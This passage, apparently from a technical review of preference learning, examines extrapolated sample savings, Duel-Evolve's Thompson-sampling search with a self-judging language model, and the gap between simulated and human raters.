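where a and b are constants. If two methods follow such curves, the saving grows as a power of n. An increase from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million requires the exponent b to be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.9, the saving at a million choices would be about 340, and if it were 2.5, about 3,500. Small errors in the fit therefore change the answer a great deal.

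The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, but the curves in the Gemini Nano study levelled off. If the new method levelled off at a million choices while offline training kept improving, offline training could match it with far fewer than a billion. The tenfold saving was measured in a simulation, but the thousandfold saving depends on a formula that nobody has tested at that scale.

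### Thompson sampling at answer time

A learner can also use duels to improve a single answer without training any model. Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Duel-Evolve*, do this with one language model that both writes the candidates and compares them. The arms are the candidate solutions to one problem, and each generation has three steps:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons so far. Each candidate gets a Gaussian posterior for its utility by a Laplace approximation.
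2. Draw a utility for every candidate, pair those with the highest draws and have the language model choose the winners.
3. Pick some strong or recent candidates as parents, show them to the language model with their estimated utilities, and ask it for better solutions.

Karlekar and colleagues describe step 2 as an adaptation of double Thompson sampling. Unlike the two 2024 studies, they eliminate candidates from further duels, dropping any whose upper confidence bound falls below the best lower bound. They add this elimination rule because their posterior is only approximate.

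Ignoring correlations is one source of error in the approximation. Suppose two candidates each start with a utility variance of 1 and fight 40 duels against each other, winning 20 each. These duels show that the two are nearly equal, but not whether they are good or bad. In the Laplace approximation with correlations, each utility has a variance of 0.52 and their difference has a variance of 0.10. Without correlations, each utility has a variance of 0.09 and the difference has a variance of 0.18. The simplified posterior therefore understates the uncertainty in comparing either candidate with a third, and overstates it in comparing the two with each other.

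The first test used 150 multiple-choice MathBench problems, ranging from middle school to college level, and a Gemma model with four billion parameters. After 150 generations of 12 new candidates each, Duel-Evolve answered 94% correctly, more than 20 percentage points above the next-best method. Accuracy had already risen from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations.

The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Duel-Evolve solved 37 problems (37.4%), over 12 percentage points more than two other methods that refine their answers repeatedly. Its advantage over best-of-N was smaller. Best-of-N generates all its candidates at once and selects one by the same kind of pairwise judging, so it gets much of the benefit of duels without evolving its answers.

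These results show that a language model's own comparisons can guide a search, at least on problems with a definite right answer. They provide little evidence about Thompson sampling itself, because no experiment kept the rest of the method and chose the pairs at random. Duel-Evolve uses far more computation than generating one answer. And since the same model writes and judges the answers, it can reinforce its own mistakes. If it favors confident answers over correct ones, more duels will concentrate the posterior on the wrong candidate.

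Karlekar and colleagues reduce a known order bias by having the model judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and discarding the result if the two verdicts differ. This removes many verdicts that depend on the order, but it cannot remove a preference that the model has in both orders.

### Simulated raters and real ones

In all four studies, a program replaced the human rater. The Gemini simulators learned from real people's choices and are much larger than the models in training, so the learner cannot represent their scores exactly. This makes the test demanding in one respect, but the link function is exactly the one the learner assumes. Each answer has a single hidden score, so preferences never form a cycle, and the rater's mistakes depend only on the difference between two scores.

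Only one test in the two 2024 studies did not use a hidden score. In that test, Liu and colleagues replaced their usual rater with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, which read both summaries and chose between them. SEA was still the best method, but the win rates varied more and the two rival methods, APL and XPO, switched order. APL, which had learned faster than passive training with the smallest model, finished behind passive training. XPO, which had helped only slightly with the smallest model and not at all with the larger ones, finished ahead of it. The ranking of methods may therefore depend on the rater.

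Some human raters give more reliable or more relevant answers than others, so *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of rater as part of the problem. None of the four studies lets the learner choose whom to ask. Their learners also treat every answer as equally reliable, which can make a posterior far too certain when some raters are careless.

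How much a learner gains from repeating a question also depends on whether it asks one person or many. Dwaracherla and colleagues believe that most of the randomness in their simulator represents disagreement between people, since one person is unlikely to give different answers to the same question. If so, showing the same pair to ten people provides ten pieces of evidence about the average preference, while showing it to one person ten times provides little more than one. A learner using the Bradley–Terry likelihood would still treat that one person's answers as ten pieces of evidence.

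A test with people would be expensive but feasible. At one minute per choice, 200,000 choices would take about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of full-time work for one person. The learner that needs fewer than 20,000 choices would take at most 333 hours. The two methods could not share their labels, because each shows the raters different answers. To find out whether Thompson sampling explains the smaller number of choices, the researchers would also need online runs with random pairs, infomax and double posterior sampling, using the same language model and pool of raters.
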